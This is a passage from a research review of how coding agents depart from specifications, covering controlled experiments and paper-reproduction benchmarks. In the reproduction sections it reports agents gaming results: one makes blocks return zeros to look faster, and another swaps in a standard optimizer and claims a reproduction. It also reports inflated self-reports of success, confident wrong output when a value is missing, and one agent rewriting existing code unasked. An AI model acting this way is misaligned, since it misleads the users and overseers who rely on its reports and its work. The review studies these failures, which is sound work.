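Zhou and colleagues do give counts out of a known total, but for programs where the user had not specified a method. They also had a language model judge which of two programs followed its plan more faithfully, but this doesn't show how often either program departed from its plan. The model agreed with the majority of human experts in only 24 of 40 cases.

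There seems to be no controlled test of whether agents follow prescribed judgement steps, but the logs from *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) might provide material for one. This benchmark gave three agents five attempts at each question about a set of databases. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on a single attempt. The researchers cut off network access partly to stop agents downloading the correct labels for a collection of news articles, which suggests that some questions require sorting text by meaning. The benchmark scores only the answers, but the researchers released the full logs, so someone could check whether the agents read the articles or matched keywords.

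To test this directly, researchers would give several agents the same specification many times, tell them that the program may call a language model, and have people read the code for the judgement step. They would also need to test a second version that gives an exact rule for that step. Agents also depart from exact rules, so without this comparison researchers couldn't tell whether a step that needs judgement makes agents more likely to depart from the specification.

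## Controlled experiments: instructions that run against a model's habits

A coding agent may replace a step that requires judgement with keyword matching because the step is hard to turn into code, or because keyword matching is what the agent usually writes. Case reports can't distinguish between these explanations, because each report covers only one instruction in one setting. In an experiment, researchers can keep the task the same and change only the instruction.

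Several of these experiments are relevant to default bias, a model's tendency to write its usual implementation even when the user explicitly asks for something else. Almost all of them use rules that are easy to code, such as a ban on one library, and some test a model's single reply rather than an agent's work.

### Rules that forbid the usual tool

Programming prompts often repeat the same list of technical rules. To make such prompts shorter, Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, tested whether models follow the list as well when it consists of short tags. The main experiment, from April 2026, used 12 tasks, including a to-do board for a web page, a rate limiter for a server and a scheduler in Python. Each task came with six rules, two of which Tang marked in advance as counter-intuitive because they require the model to avoid the implementation it would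 probably use.

Seven combinations of models did every task with each of three wordings of the rules. The longest wording averaged 428 characters per task. The shortest, which used tags such as "[Y]CSS_MODULES" instead of sentences, averaged 122. In each run, one model call designed the program, a second wrote it and a third reviewed it. A script then searched the code for signs that it kept or broke each rule.

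The wording made no detectable difference. On average, programs followed 97.2% of the rules with tags, 96.3% with short phrases and 97.0% with full sentences. The kind of rule mattered more. Programs followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones.

The 247 completed runs produced 1,482 checks, of which 47 failed. Tang attributes 36 of the failures (77%) to default bias. All 36 concern web page styling and come from just two tasks. The rules for these tasks required CSS Modules, which keep colours, spacing and so on in a separate file, but the models wrote the styling directly into the page's code in 17 of 21 runs of one task and 19 of 21 runs of the other.

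This is weaker evidence of default bias than it looks, because another rule in the task with 17 failures required the whole program to be in one file, which is incompatible with CSS Modules. Tang acknowledges the conflict, treats five failures as contested, and notes that 42 failures would remain without them. But both rules applied to all 21 runs of that task, so the conflict could also explain the 17 failures that Tang attributes to default bias. (The 17 and the 5 also add up to 22, one more than the number of runs.) No run in the experiment broke the rule on output format, which is consistent with the models keeping to a single file and giving up CSS Modules. The same may have happened in the other styling task, because Tang describes the whole experiment as single-file code generation.

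In a smaller follow-up that did not involve styling, Claude Opus wrote four other programs under eight counter-intuitive rules, with nine runs per rule. It followed seven of the rules in every run, including a ban on Python's standard logging library, but broke the eighth every time. That rule banned urllib, Python's standard library for web requests and web addresses, and told the model to use a raw network connection instead. Opus did use the raw connection, but it also used a part of urllib that splits a web address into its components. Tang suggests the ban may have been too broad, and a user who writes "no urllib" might well mean only the part that makes requests.

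The models usually followed rules that went against their habits but consistently failed on a few. It is hard to predict which ones, since Tang expected all eight rules in the follow-up to be difficult.

Even simple rules were hard to score. Tang's script first reported 73 failures, and corrections removed 26 of them. Some of the script's errors came from banned words that appeared only in comments. When the model that reviewed the code disagreed with the script, it was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11.

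### A familiar symbol with a new meaning

A rule can be difficult because it is new to the model or because it contradicts something the model has learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026; first version October 2025) found a way to separate these two causes in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a program and formal rules defining what each symbol in it does, then asked for the final values of the variables.

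The rules came in three versions. In the standard version, "5 + 2" is 7. In the swapped version, the plus sign means subtraction, so "5 + 2" is 3. In the third version, a character from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models rarely encounter, replaces the plus sign, and the answer is again 7. A model that ignores the rules and relies on habit would answer 7 in the swapped version.

The table gives the share of correct answers on 162 short programs for five of the 11 models.

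| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Swapping the meanings of symbols hurt performance much more than introducing new symbols, so the main problem on these programs was the symbols' old meanings rather than the novelty of the rules. Most of the models could also read the rules, since they matched them to descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test, even for the swapped version.

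Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, was barely affected on the shorter programs. On much longer, machine-generated programs (median 794 lines), its accuracy fell from 69% to 39% with swapped meanings and to 47% with new symbols. On long programs, then, unfamiliar symbols lowered its accuracy nearly as much as symbols that contradicted their usual meanings.

Unlike in Tang's result, how the rules were written sometimes made a big difference. A different formal notation raised QwQ's score on swapped meanings from 7% to 71% but lowered o3-mini's from 63% to 41%.

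These models predicted what programs would do rather than writing them. A coding agent has to get an unusual definition right only once, in the code, and the computer then applies it every time. Still, a specification can cause the same kind of conflict if it uses an ordinary word in a special sense. If the complaint procedure defines "duplicates" as complaints that one repair would resolve, an agent might instead write code that looks for identical texts, because that is what "duplicate" usually means in a program.

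In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in written code. They renamed parts of a software library and recorded which names the agents used. Agents got 30% of the renamed terms right when there were five, and 18% when there were ten or more. The agents mixed the old and new names in one file for 8% of the terms when there were five, and for 39% when there were nineteen.

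Models had much less trouble with invented libraries. Mohammadi and colleagues made up four, so no model could have learned their rules beforehand. Without the rules, no model met a single requirement in 154 trials. With the rules and the old code in the prompt, models met at least 9 of 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials. This test differs from the swapped-symbol experiment in other ways too, but together they suggest that models can use rules they have never seen and have more trouble with rules that nearly match ones they know.

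### Many requirements at once

An agent may miss a requirement simply because real specifications contain so many. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven requirements each. A requirement might be to sort a list without the built-in sorting functions, or to round the result to two decimal places. GPT-4o-mini read each program and judged whether it was correct and met each requirement.

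| Model | Average share of requirements met | Programs that met all of them | Programs that met all of them and were fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 58.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

The study's abstract puts full adherence for strong models at 39–66%, a range that leaves out o3-mini, the best of them.

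The gap between the first two columns comes mostly from multiplying the success rates for individual requirements. If a model meets each requirement 92.4% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will meet all seven in 0.924⁷, or about 58%, of programs. GPT-4o did slightly better than that. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 79%, against an actual 84%. Gunnu and colleagues also found that full adherence falls as the number of requirements grows, but this would happen even if each requirement stayed as easy as before. Showing that requirements interfere with each other would require evidence that the success rate for each one falls as others are added.

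About 18% of GPT-4o's programs met every requirement without being fully correct. A program can also be correct but break a requirement, which is closer to a substitution. In an example from the study, the model was asked to write a registration service that stores passwords in scrambled form, and it wrote one that stores them as plain text. The three scores do not show how often correct programs broke a requirement.

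All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and each answered in a single reply. GPT-4o-mini wrote many of the requirements that it later judged.

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested coding agents by keeping a program's required behaviour fixed and adding requirements about its structure in stages. The program was the server for a website with articles, comments and user profiles. It had to offer 19 operations, and 291 automatic checks tested its behaviour.

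At the first stage, the specification required only a particular web framework, a ready-made skeleton for such servers. Later stages added as many as three more requirements: dividing the code into four layers with separate folders, storing the data in a particular database, and accessing that database through a particular library. The table shows the share of checks passed in four of the set-ups. Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands are open-source agents that can run different models.

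| Agent and model | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

The eight set-ups that passed more than half of the checks at the first stage lost an average of 30 percentage points by the last stage. Dente and colleagues presented the study at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, but newer models had overtaken the ones they tested by then.

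The agents mostly obeyed the structural requirements. A program that broke one scored zero, but even without this penalty the average loss is still 28 points. A language model analyzed the failed runs and attributed only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures, and none of MiniMax-M2.5's, to a broken structural requirement. Failed programs typically had the right structure but did not work, whereas in most of the case reports the program ran but used the wrong method.

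The requirements also differed in how much work they added. Prescribing a database lowered scores by 14 to 19 points and prescribing the four layers lowered them by 9, while prescribing the access library lowered them by less than 2, which is within the margin of error. The library rule is the most similar to prescribing a method, because the agent has to use the database anyway and the rule only specifies how. A database requires extra code that can go wrong, and faulty queries were among the most common errors. The decline therefore seems to depend more on the amount of difficult work than on the number of rules.

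### Agents that follow outdated rules

If default bias were strong everywhere, agents would often ignore simple written conventions. Two experiments from the second half of 2026 found the opposite.

Mohammadi and colleagues built projects in which a written standard contradicted the existing code. For example, the standard might require amounts of money in whole cents while the code used decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. In 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every contested choice. They did so even when the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one.

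A further comparison covered 3,385 choices in 30 trials. When the agents had no standard, only code that showed the better practice, they used that practice in 33% of their choices. They used it in 100% when a standard required it and in 0% when a standard required the worse practice. The agents evidently had habits, since without a standard they departed from the code they saw two-thirds of the time, but one written rule was enough to override those habits.

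In October 2026, Xu and Wu studied the same conflict with much newer models in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. A project's instruction file can go out of date when the team changes its code without updating the file. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require agents to report messages with Python's `print` while every module used the logging library.

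The agents then had to add a feature, which involved four or five choices between such conventions. The request described only what the feature should do. There were 16 kinds of convention, and each was tested in both directions. In some projects, for example, the file required logging and the code used "print", and in others the reverse. An agent that always used its preferred convention would therefore match the file only about half the time.

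Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice. They then did every project twice more with one sentence added to the user's own instruction file. The added sentence told them to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. This gave 320 runs.

| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex, no sentence | Codex, with sentence |
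|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Without the sentence, 649 of the 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code, and the rest matched the outdated file or neither.

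Claude Code almost always mentioned the conflict in its closing message but followed the file anyway. Codex usually followed the file without comment. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu explain the preference for the file by how each text reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, but the existing code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a sentence saying which source to follow would probably work whatever the reason for the original preference. The earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues also doesn't establish whether the cause is authority, the form of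 the text or the order of reading.

The exceptions were conventions for representing money and handling configuration, where Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. It may have been more cautious where a mismatch could produce wrong results, but the experiment did not test this.

Current agents follow written instructions about simple conventions even when all the surrounding code follows the opposite convention, which makes it hard to argue that they depart from specifications because they ignore instructions in general. But the agents already know how to write both versions of each convention, and each takes about a line of code, so the experiment provides little evidence about steps that an agent doesn't know how to code.

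### Omitted comments and invented values

Agents do not follow every simple rule so reliably. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with an instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Following this rule requires no interpretation or translation. No model wrote the comment without the instruction.

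With the instruction, Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. Neither the length of the instruction file (25 lines or 500) nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference. Adding a second file with a contradictory rule had no visible effect either. The rate was 63.7% without that file and 64.1% with it.

The task made a much bigger difference. Sonnet included the comment in 84% of functions when it built a button, but in only 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds of including the comment dropping by about 5.6% with each additional function. McMillan noticed this trend only while analysing the data, and it wasn't steady and didn't appear in every task.

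It is unclear why agents followed this rule much less often than the conventions in outdated files. Newer models may be part of the reason. Opus 4.7 included the comment in about 82% of functions, although it ran on a newer version of Claude Code. Another possible reason is that an agent has to choose between "print" and logging whenever it reports a message, so the convention comes up each time. The comment is an extra, and the function works just as well without it. Some steps in a specification are extras too, such as considering a second possible cause for each complaint.

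An agent may also be unable to carry out a step. In one test by Mohammadi and colleagues, every edit needed a value that the researchers had removed from the project. The correct response was to report that the value was missing.

| Model | Trials in which it reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 8 |
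| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 delivered wrong work with apparent confidence every time. A missing value is different from a judgement step, but both leave the agent without something it needs to write exact code. If models respond to judgement steps as they do to missing values, the choice of model may largely determine whether the agent reports a departure from the specification. The samples are too small to rank models with similar results.

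### Why none of these experiments isolates difficult translation

An agent might depart from a step because the step is hard to turn into code, the method is unfamiliar, the specification contains many rules, or two rules conflict. Each experiment varies some of these factors but doesn't separate the effects of others.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
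| Tang | Wording, and whether a rule opposes a default | Default bias and conflict between rules |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues | Usual, swapped or new symbols | Little on short programs, but the models wrote no code |
| CIFE | Number and kind of requirements | Number of rules and the chance of at least one error |
| Constraint decay | Structural requirements | Number of rules and amount of work |
| Xu and Wu | Which source takes precedence | Little, but every convention is easy to code |
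| McMillan | Size and layout of the instruction file | Little, but the only rule is trivial |

None of them compares a judgement step with an exact one. A fair comparison is hard to set up because the two steps would usually also differ in subject, wording and purpose.

The complaint example suggests a way around this. Every version of the specification would contain the same sentence, "put two complaints in the same group if one repair would resolve both." In half of the versions, the data would include a column where support staff had recorded the repair each complaint needs, so the step would be an exact comparison of two entries. In the other half, the column would be missing, and the program would have to judge whether one repair would resolve both complaints.

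Researchers could vary the other three factors at the same time:

- **Familiarity.** They would first run the agents with no method specified, to see what they write by default. Some specifications would then use a step that agents often write unprompted, perhaps grouping by topic, and others a step that they almost never write.
- **Number of rules.** Half of the versions would add nine simple rules, for example about file names and date formats.
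- **Conflict.** Half would include a line in the instruction file that tells the agent to group complaints by date.

Four factors with two settings each give 16 versions of each specification. With 20 specifications from different fields and three runs of each version, testing one agent would take 960 runs, fewer than McMillan's 1,650 sessions.

Every prompt should give the agent permission to call a language model and include a working example of such a call. Then, if the agent uses keywords instead, missing documentation can't be the reason. The researchers should also ask the language model directly to judge some pairs of complaints. If it can't judge them, a program that calls it would fail even if the program followed the specification.

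The people who read the code should not know which version the agent received. They would also run each program on complaints that the specified method and the likely shortcuts group differently. The agent's closing message would show whether it reported departing from the specified method.

If agents depart from the specification more often when the column is missing, even for familiar steps with no extra rules or conflicts, that would be good evidence that how hard a step is to turn into code matters in itself. If the difference appears only for steps that agents rarely write unprompted, their habits are at least part of the cause.

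An agent might still avoid calling a language model only because the call takes more code than comparing two columns. A third version could test this by putting the recorded repairs in an online service that the program has to query, so that the step is exact but still needs an outside call. If agents reliably query the service but replace the language model's judgement with a check for shared words, the extra work is unlikely to be the reason.

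## Reproduction studies: rebuilding published methods from their description

The method section of a scientific paper is well suited to testing whether agents follow specifications. It describes, in prose and equations, an explicit procedure that anyone reproducing the finding has to follow. It also has no software tests that define success, so an agent has to judge its code mainly by comparing it with the text.

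Papers can be awkward to use as specifications because researchers write them to communicate findings, not to guide programmers. A paper may describe the main algorithm in one section and its settings in an appendix. Most of the steps are exact, though, so reproduction studies show more about how agents handle unfamiliar, scattered or laborious steps than about how they handle steps that require judgement.

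People find the task hard too. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2019 effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. PaperBench (2025) gives coding agents a similar test, which is to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without the original code. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements that the papers' authors helped write. The grades show how many requirements an agent met, but PaperBench does not sort the failures by kind.

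### How much of the method ends up in the code

In August 2026, Hu, Pan and colleagues published *SA-Bench*, a benchmark that does sort failures by type. They began by reading the verdicts on 312 requirements that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed in five PaperBench papers. In one case, a network layer had 64 output channels instead of 32. In another, the code processed 295 prompts instead of 1,199. The failures fell into four groups: wrong numbers, wrong or missing parts of the method, missing parts of the experimental protocol (such as datasets and comparisons), and steps in the wrong order.

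The benchmark splits 30 papers from three major 2025 machine-learning conferences into small claims about what the code must do. Language models proposed the claims, and human reviewers corrected them and rejected about 17%. This left 1,491 claims, about 50 per paper. Each claim corresponds to a particular passage in the paper and must be checkable by reading the code, which excludes most steps that require judgement.

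Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o then each tried to rebuild the papers in three harnesses. The first was a minimal loop. The second was OpenHands, a general-purpose harness that runs the code and shows the model any errors. The third was PaperCoder, which is built for this task and has the model plan the program and analyse the paper before it writes any code. The 12 combinations of model and harness produced 360 programs. GPT-5.5 scored each one against the claims on a five-level scale by reading the code without running it.

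| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code does everything the claim requires | All the settings match |
| 0.75 | The core is right, with a minor deviation | The paper trains with an algorithm called Adam, and the code uses a close variant |
| 0.5 | The main logic is there, but an important part is missing | The code has the right formula for the training error but leaves out a term |
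| 0.25 | A different approach replaces the core | The code measures the training error with another formula |
| 0 | The code has nothing for the claim, or contradicts it | The paper compares its method with three others, and the code includes none of them |

One of the scored claims comes from a paper on Adjoint Matching, a way of fine-tuning models that generate images. Such a model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. The claim requires the code to compute each step from this formula:

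dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB, where b(x, t) = κ(t)·x + (σ(t)²/2 + η(t))·s(x, t)

The first term moves the image in a direction b, which depends on the model's learned function s, and the second adds fresh noise. The quantities κ, σ and η change over time according to formulas in the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that computes σ and η, and one of its files quotes the formula for dX, so searching the code for the paper's formula would find it. But the judge found no code that assembles the pieces into b, and the evaluation code uses a different version of the process, without noise. The claim scored 0.25.

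The 360 programs scored 0.221 on average. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in PaperCoder, scored 0.301, and the worst, GPT-4o in the minimal loop, scored 0.081. Most claims that scored above zero got only partial credit, so these scores are not percentages of correct steps. The table shows the results by type of claim. The share at 0.25 is 100% minus the two neighbouring columns.

| Type of claim | Claims | Mean score | Scored 0 | Scored 0.25 | Scored 0.5 or more |
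|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 523 | 0.290 | 39.6% | 31.7% | 28.7% |
| Method | 503 | 0.244 | 35.8% | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| Step order | 165 | 0.190 | 33.7% | 60.4% | 5.9% |
| Experimental protocol | 300 | 0.160 | 44.8% | 51.5% | 3.7% |

Of the judgements on method claims, 46% were at 0.25, the level for replacing the core of the method, and only 5.4% were at full marks. Substitution may therefore be the most common outcome for a method step, but the 46% includes at least one other kind of failure. On the Adjoint Matching claim, which also scored 0.25, the agent wrote some of the pieces but failed to put them together.

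Hu and colleagues think the differences between the types reflect how much work each claim takes. An agent can copy a number and can write most formulas in a few lines, but an experimental protocol may involve several datasets and rival methods, each with its own details. Dente and colleagues similarly found that scores dropped most when a requirement added a lot of difficult work. In the benchmark's table, the agents in the three weakest combinations scored lower on numbers than on methods, which contradicts the claim in its summary that the types come in the same order in all 12 combinations.

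About 39% of all judgements were zeros, which Hu and colleagues sorted by cause. In 40.8% of the zeros, the code used recognisable names from the claim but did something else. Another 16.2% were stubs. In 8.0%, the claim required a standard method or dataset that the paper names without explaining. About 30% did not fit a single category. They conclude that agents attempt most requirements but implement them incorrectly.

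This breakdown is questionable. The researchers produced it by searching the judge's written reasons for keywords. They also describe a filter that gives a claim zero before it reaches the judge, for example when none of the claim's keywords appear in the code. They estimate that the filter removes 30–40% of all claims, which would account for at least three-quarters of the zeros. The judge would then have scored at most a quarter of the zeros, so it is unclear how it could have found mismatched code in 40.8% of the zeros.

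The scores are more reliable, but they are probably too low. The judge is instructed to prefer a lower score unless the required mechanism is visible in the code. It also reads only short excerpts, so it can miss an implementation later in the same file. People who checked 200 of its scores agreed with about 87%, but they seem to have checked them against the evidence the judge itself had found.

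The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and both lower the average. In one run, GPT-4o stopped after 30 seconds without writing any code. Claude and DeepSeek did better, averaging 0.283 and 0.263 across the three harnesses. Each run was limited to 45 minutes, which is short for rebuilding a whole paper, although many runs ended well before that. Newer models with more time would probably score higher, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much higher.

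Running the code hardly helped the stronger models. Compared with the minimal loop, OpenHands raised Claude's score by only 0.005 and DeepSeek's by 0.014. The wrong algorithm can run without errors, so Hu and colleagues suggest that harnesses also check the code against the specification.

### Familiar designs in place of the paper's

Hu and colleagues looked more closely at one of the two lowest-scoring papers, which describes SAM 2, a model that picks out objects in images and videos. Their examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in OpenHands.

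The paper's image encoder, which turns an image into numbers, is Hiera, a design that works in stages at different resolutions. The agent instead wrote a standard Vision Transformer, a very common design that keeps the same resolution throughout. To follow an object through a video, SAM 2 has each location in the current frame draw on stored features from six earlier frames. The agent joined the earlier frames to the current one and ran an ordinary attention step over all of them. The paper's evaluation uses nine datasets of one kind. The agent wrote a script for one, a skeleton for another, and placeholders for the other seven.

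The remaining example is the closest to a judgement step. The SAM 2 team created its training data in three phases, with people labelling videos with increasing help from the model. The agent wrote a file that loads the finished dataset, "treating the engine's output as if it were the engine itself". The program could at least have included a way for people to enter labels, much as the career-advice program in the study by Zhou and colleagues could have included a form for its human expert. The shortcut is easier to defend here, because someone who only wants to train the model doesn't need to label the videos again.

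Hu and colleagues find that agents often "gravitate toward familiar implementation templates". This resembles the default bias found in controlled experiments, but a few examples from one paper can't establish that familiarity is the cause. Familiar templates are also less work to write, which could explain the choice just as well.

Agents may also fall back on defaults because they overlook a detail. In a run with the best combination, the agent trained on 10,000 game levels, although the paper specifies 900,000 in an appendix. Hu and colleagues suspect that the easiest papers have a single algorithm box and one table of settings, while the hardest spread the details over several sections of prose. They have no measure of how scattered a specification is, so they present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They also found that papers with more claims tended to score lower (a correlation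 of −0.43), but longer papers could be harder however well they are organised.

### When the agent must also reproduce the result

A program can differ from a paper in many details and still support the same finding, so Salunkhe and colleagues graded agents on whether they could obtain the published result. Their September 2026 benchmark covers 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance and set how close the agent had to get to it and how much computing time it could use. The agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released.

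For 34 papers, the code, data and trained model were available. For another 33, the trained model was missing, so the agent had to train it. The last 33 had no code, so the agent had to implement the method from its description.

| Agent | Everything released | No trained model | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
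| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

Every agent did worst when it had to write the method itself. The best rate fell from 41% with everything released to 27% without a trained model and 15% without code. Each column covers different papers, which could explain part of the drop. Each agent tried each paper only once, so small differences mean little. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the benchmark does not show what the strongest models can do.

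Computing time was usually not the obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The agents mostly stopped by themselves.

An agent can follow the method faithfully and still get a wrong result, because random variation or different hardware can change the numbers. A language model read the transcripts and gave almost every run one main label. The labels help separate these runs from those where the agent departed from the method. The table covers the 132 attempts at papers without code.

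| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 13 |
| Followed the method but missed the result | 15 |
| Wrote the method, or part of it, without checking it | 38 |
| Ran a different experiment | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 10 |
| Other failures, or no label | 32 |

By these labels, 28 of the 132 attempts (21%) followed the method, about twice as many as reproduced the result. The true number could be higher, because the agent never found out whether the 38 unchecked programs followed the method, and some of them may have.

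### Unchecked code and easier methods

Of the 400 attempts, 63 were labeled as writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. These numbers are the closest thing a paper has to tests. Most papers also report results for a simpler baseline, so an agent can rebuild the baseline first and check whether it gets the same figure.

The paper's baseline classified 61.4% of the test images correctly, but MiniMax-M2.7's copy managed only 54.2%. The gap clearly showed that something basic was wrong, but the agent kept building on its copy. Its version of the full method reached 40.8%, compared with 65.9% in the paper. In successful runs that involved rebuilding a method, the agents compared the rebuilt part with a published number before spending computing time on it.

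In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a method partly because it was easy to code. The paper it was reproducing is about circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular behaviour, and the authors had released no code for either of the two methods involved. At its sixth step, before writing any code, the agent picked the method called EAP because it "shows the largest gap and is the cleanest to implement". The benchmark's target was the other method, which the agent never measured. It reported the EAP result instead.

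This is direct evidence that difficulty can influence an agent's choice of method, although ease was only one of the two reasons the agent gave. The benchmark also makes this mistake easier to make, because it withholds the exact configuration behind the target result, so the agent has to work it out from the paper.

In two further runs, the agent tried the specified method first and replaced it when the result was disappointing. One paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention blocks with a simpler calculation that imitates them. MiniMax-M2.7 implemented this faithfully, but the language model did not become as fast as in the paper. The agent then made the blocks return zeros, which is faster because it skips the calculation. The agent admitted this in its final report, but the auditor (Claude Sonnet 5, which graded every run) disqualified the run.

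The other paper describes a special rule for updating a network's weights during training. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented the rule and tested it on a set of images with ten categories. After two passes through the data, the network classified 11.8% of the images correctly, barely better than guessing, while a standard optimizer reached 83.3%. The agent switched to the standard optimizer, reached 89.3% accuracy against a target of 79.0%, and reported that it had reproduced the paper. Its write-up mentioned the standard optimizer but presented it as a practical version of the paper's rule. According to the auditor, the agent had trained the baseline that the paper argues against.

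The agent may have had a fair reason to distrust its first version of the rule, which multiplies by the learning rate twice and would make every step tiny if the rate is small. Either the paper's notation is unclear or the agent misread it. To report honestly, the agent would have had to say that the rule did not work as written and that the high score came from a different method.

A published number can reveal a mistake in the agent's code, as it should have with the baseline, but it also gives the agent a target that may be easier to reach by another method. Anyone who adds an expected result to a specification should probably state whether the steps or the result matters more.

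The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73 in total. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer than the auditor confirmed, 19 against 27. The auditor's decisions on which runs had succeeded matched those of human graders fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

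### Social-science results that agents largely recovered

Agents did much better in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, April 2026), which used 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper. The agents received this description, the data and copies of the results tables with the numbers removed, and had to write Python programs that filled in the tables. They never saw the paper or its code.

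Most of the important numbers in these tables are regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. Across seven combinations of model and harness, the agents' coefficients had the right sign 75% to 91% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, over 80% of the coefficients also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval.

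These figures leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it attempted, so about 70% of those it attempted were both present and compatible. Kohler and colleagues also applied a stricter standard. They graded each number, with an A for a difference of less than 2% and a B for less than 20%, and then averaged the grades for each table. The best combination got an A or B on only about 60% of the tables.

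The study measures results, so it does not directly show how closely the programs followed the described methods. A program that leaves out one control variable might still produce nearly the same coefficient. But so many coefficients would probably not have come out right if the agents had often replaced the specified regressions with something unrelated.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the machine-learning studies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are stronger than most of the models in those two studies. The methods are also more familiar, because many social-science papers apply standard regressions to new data, and Python libraries already provide those regressions. A machine-learning paper usually presents a new method, so the agent has to write the unusual part. The descriptions were also unusually convenient because they gave the regression formula for each column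 of each table.

Kohler and colleagues also repeated the work for ten papers and two agents, replacing the structured list with a looser description in ordinary prose. Grades fell by about a third of a step on average, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Prose may therefore be nearly as good as a structured list for methods of this kind. The comparison doesn't show whether scattered details are a problem, because both versions collect everything in one document.

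The agents could also have benefited from seeing a paper or its code in training. To check, the researchers compared five papers from before the models' training cutoff with five from after it. They found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Whether the agent or the text is at fault

An agent may get a different result because of a flaw in the specification. Kohler and colleagues tried to trace the errors in tables graded below B. They used a language model to find where the agent's code differed from the original. To explain the differences, the model checked whether data was missing, the paper failed to describe the original code properly, the extracted description had left something out, or the agent had not followed that description.

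The largest share of divergences came from papers that were incomplete or did not match their own code. For example, one paper does not explain how its data codes political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another paper reports an F-statistic without specifying which type. Claude Code used the one its software library provided, while GPT-5.4 worked out the right one. The agents' own errors were the second-largest source of divergences, and a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents.

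In both examples, the agents filled a gap in the text without contradicting it. The stronger agent guessed better, so the same gap led to a visible error only for the weaker one. None of these agents could ask the authors, which would have settled both questions quickly.

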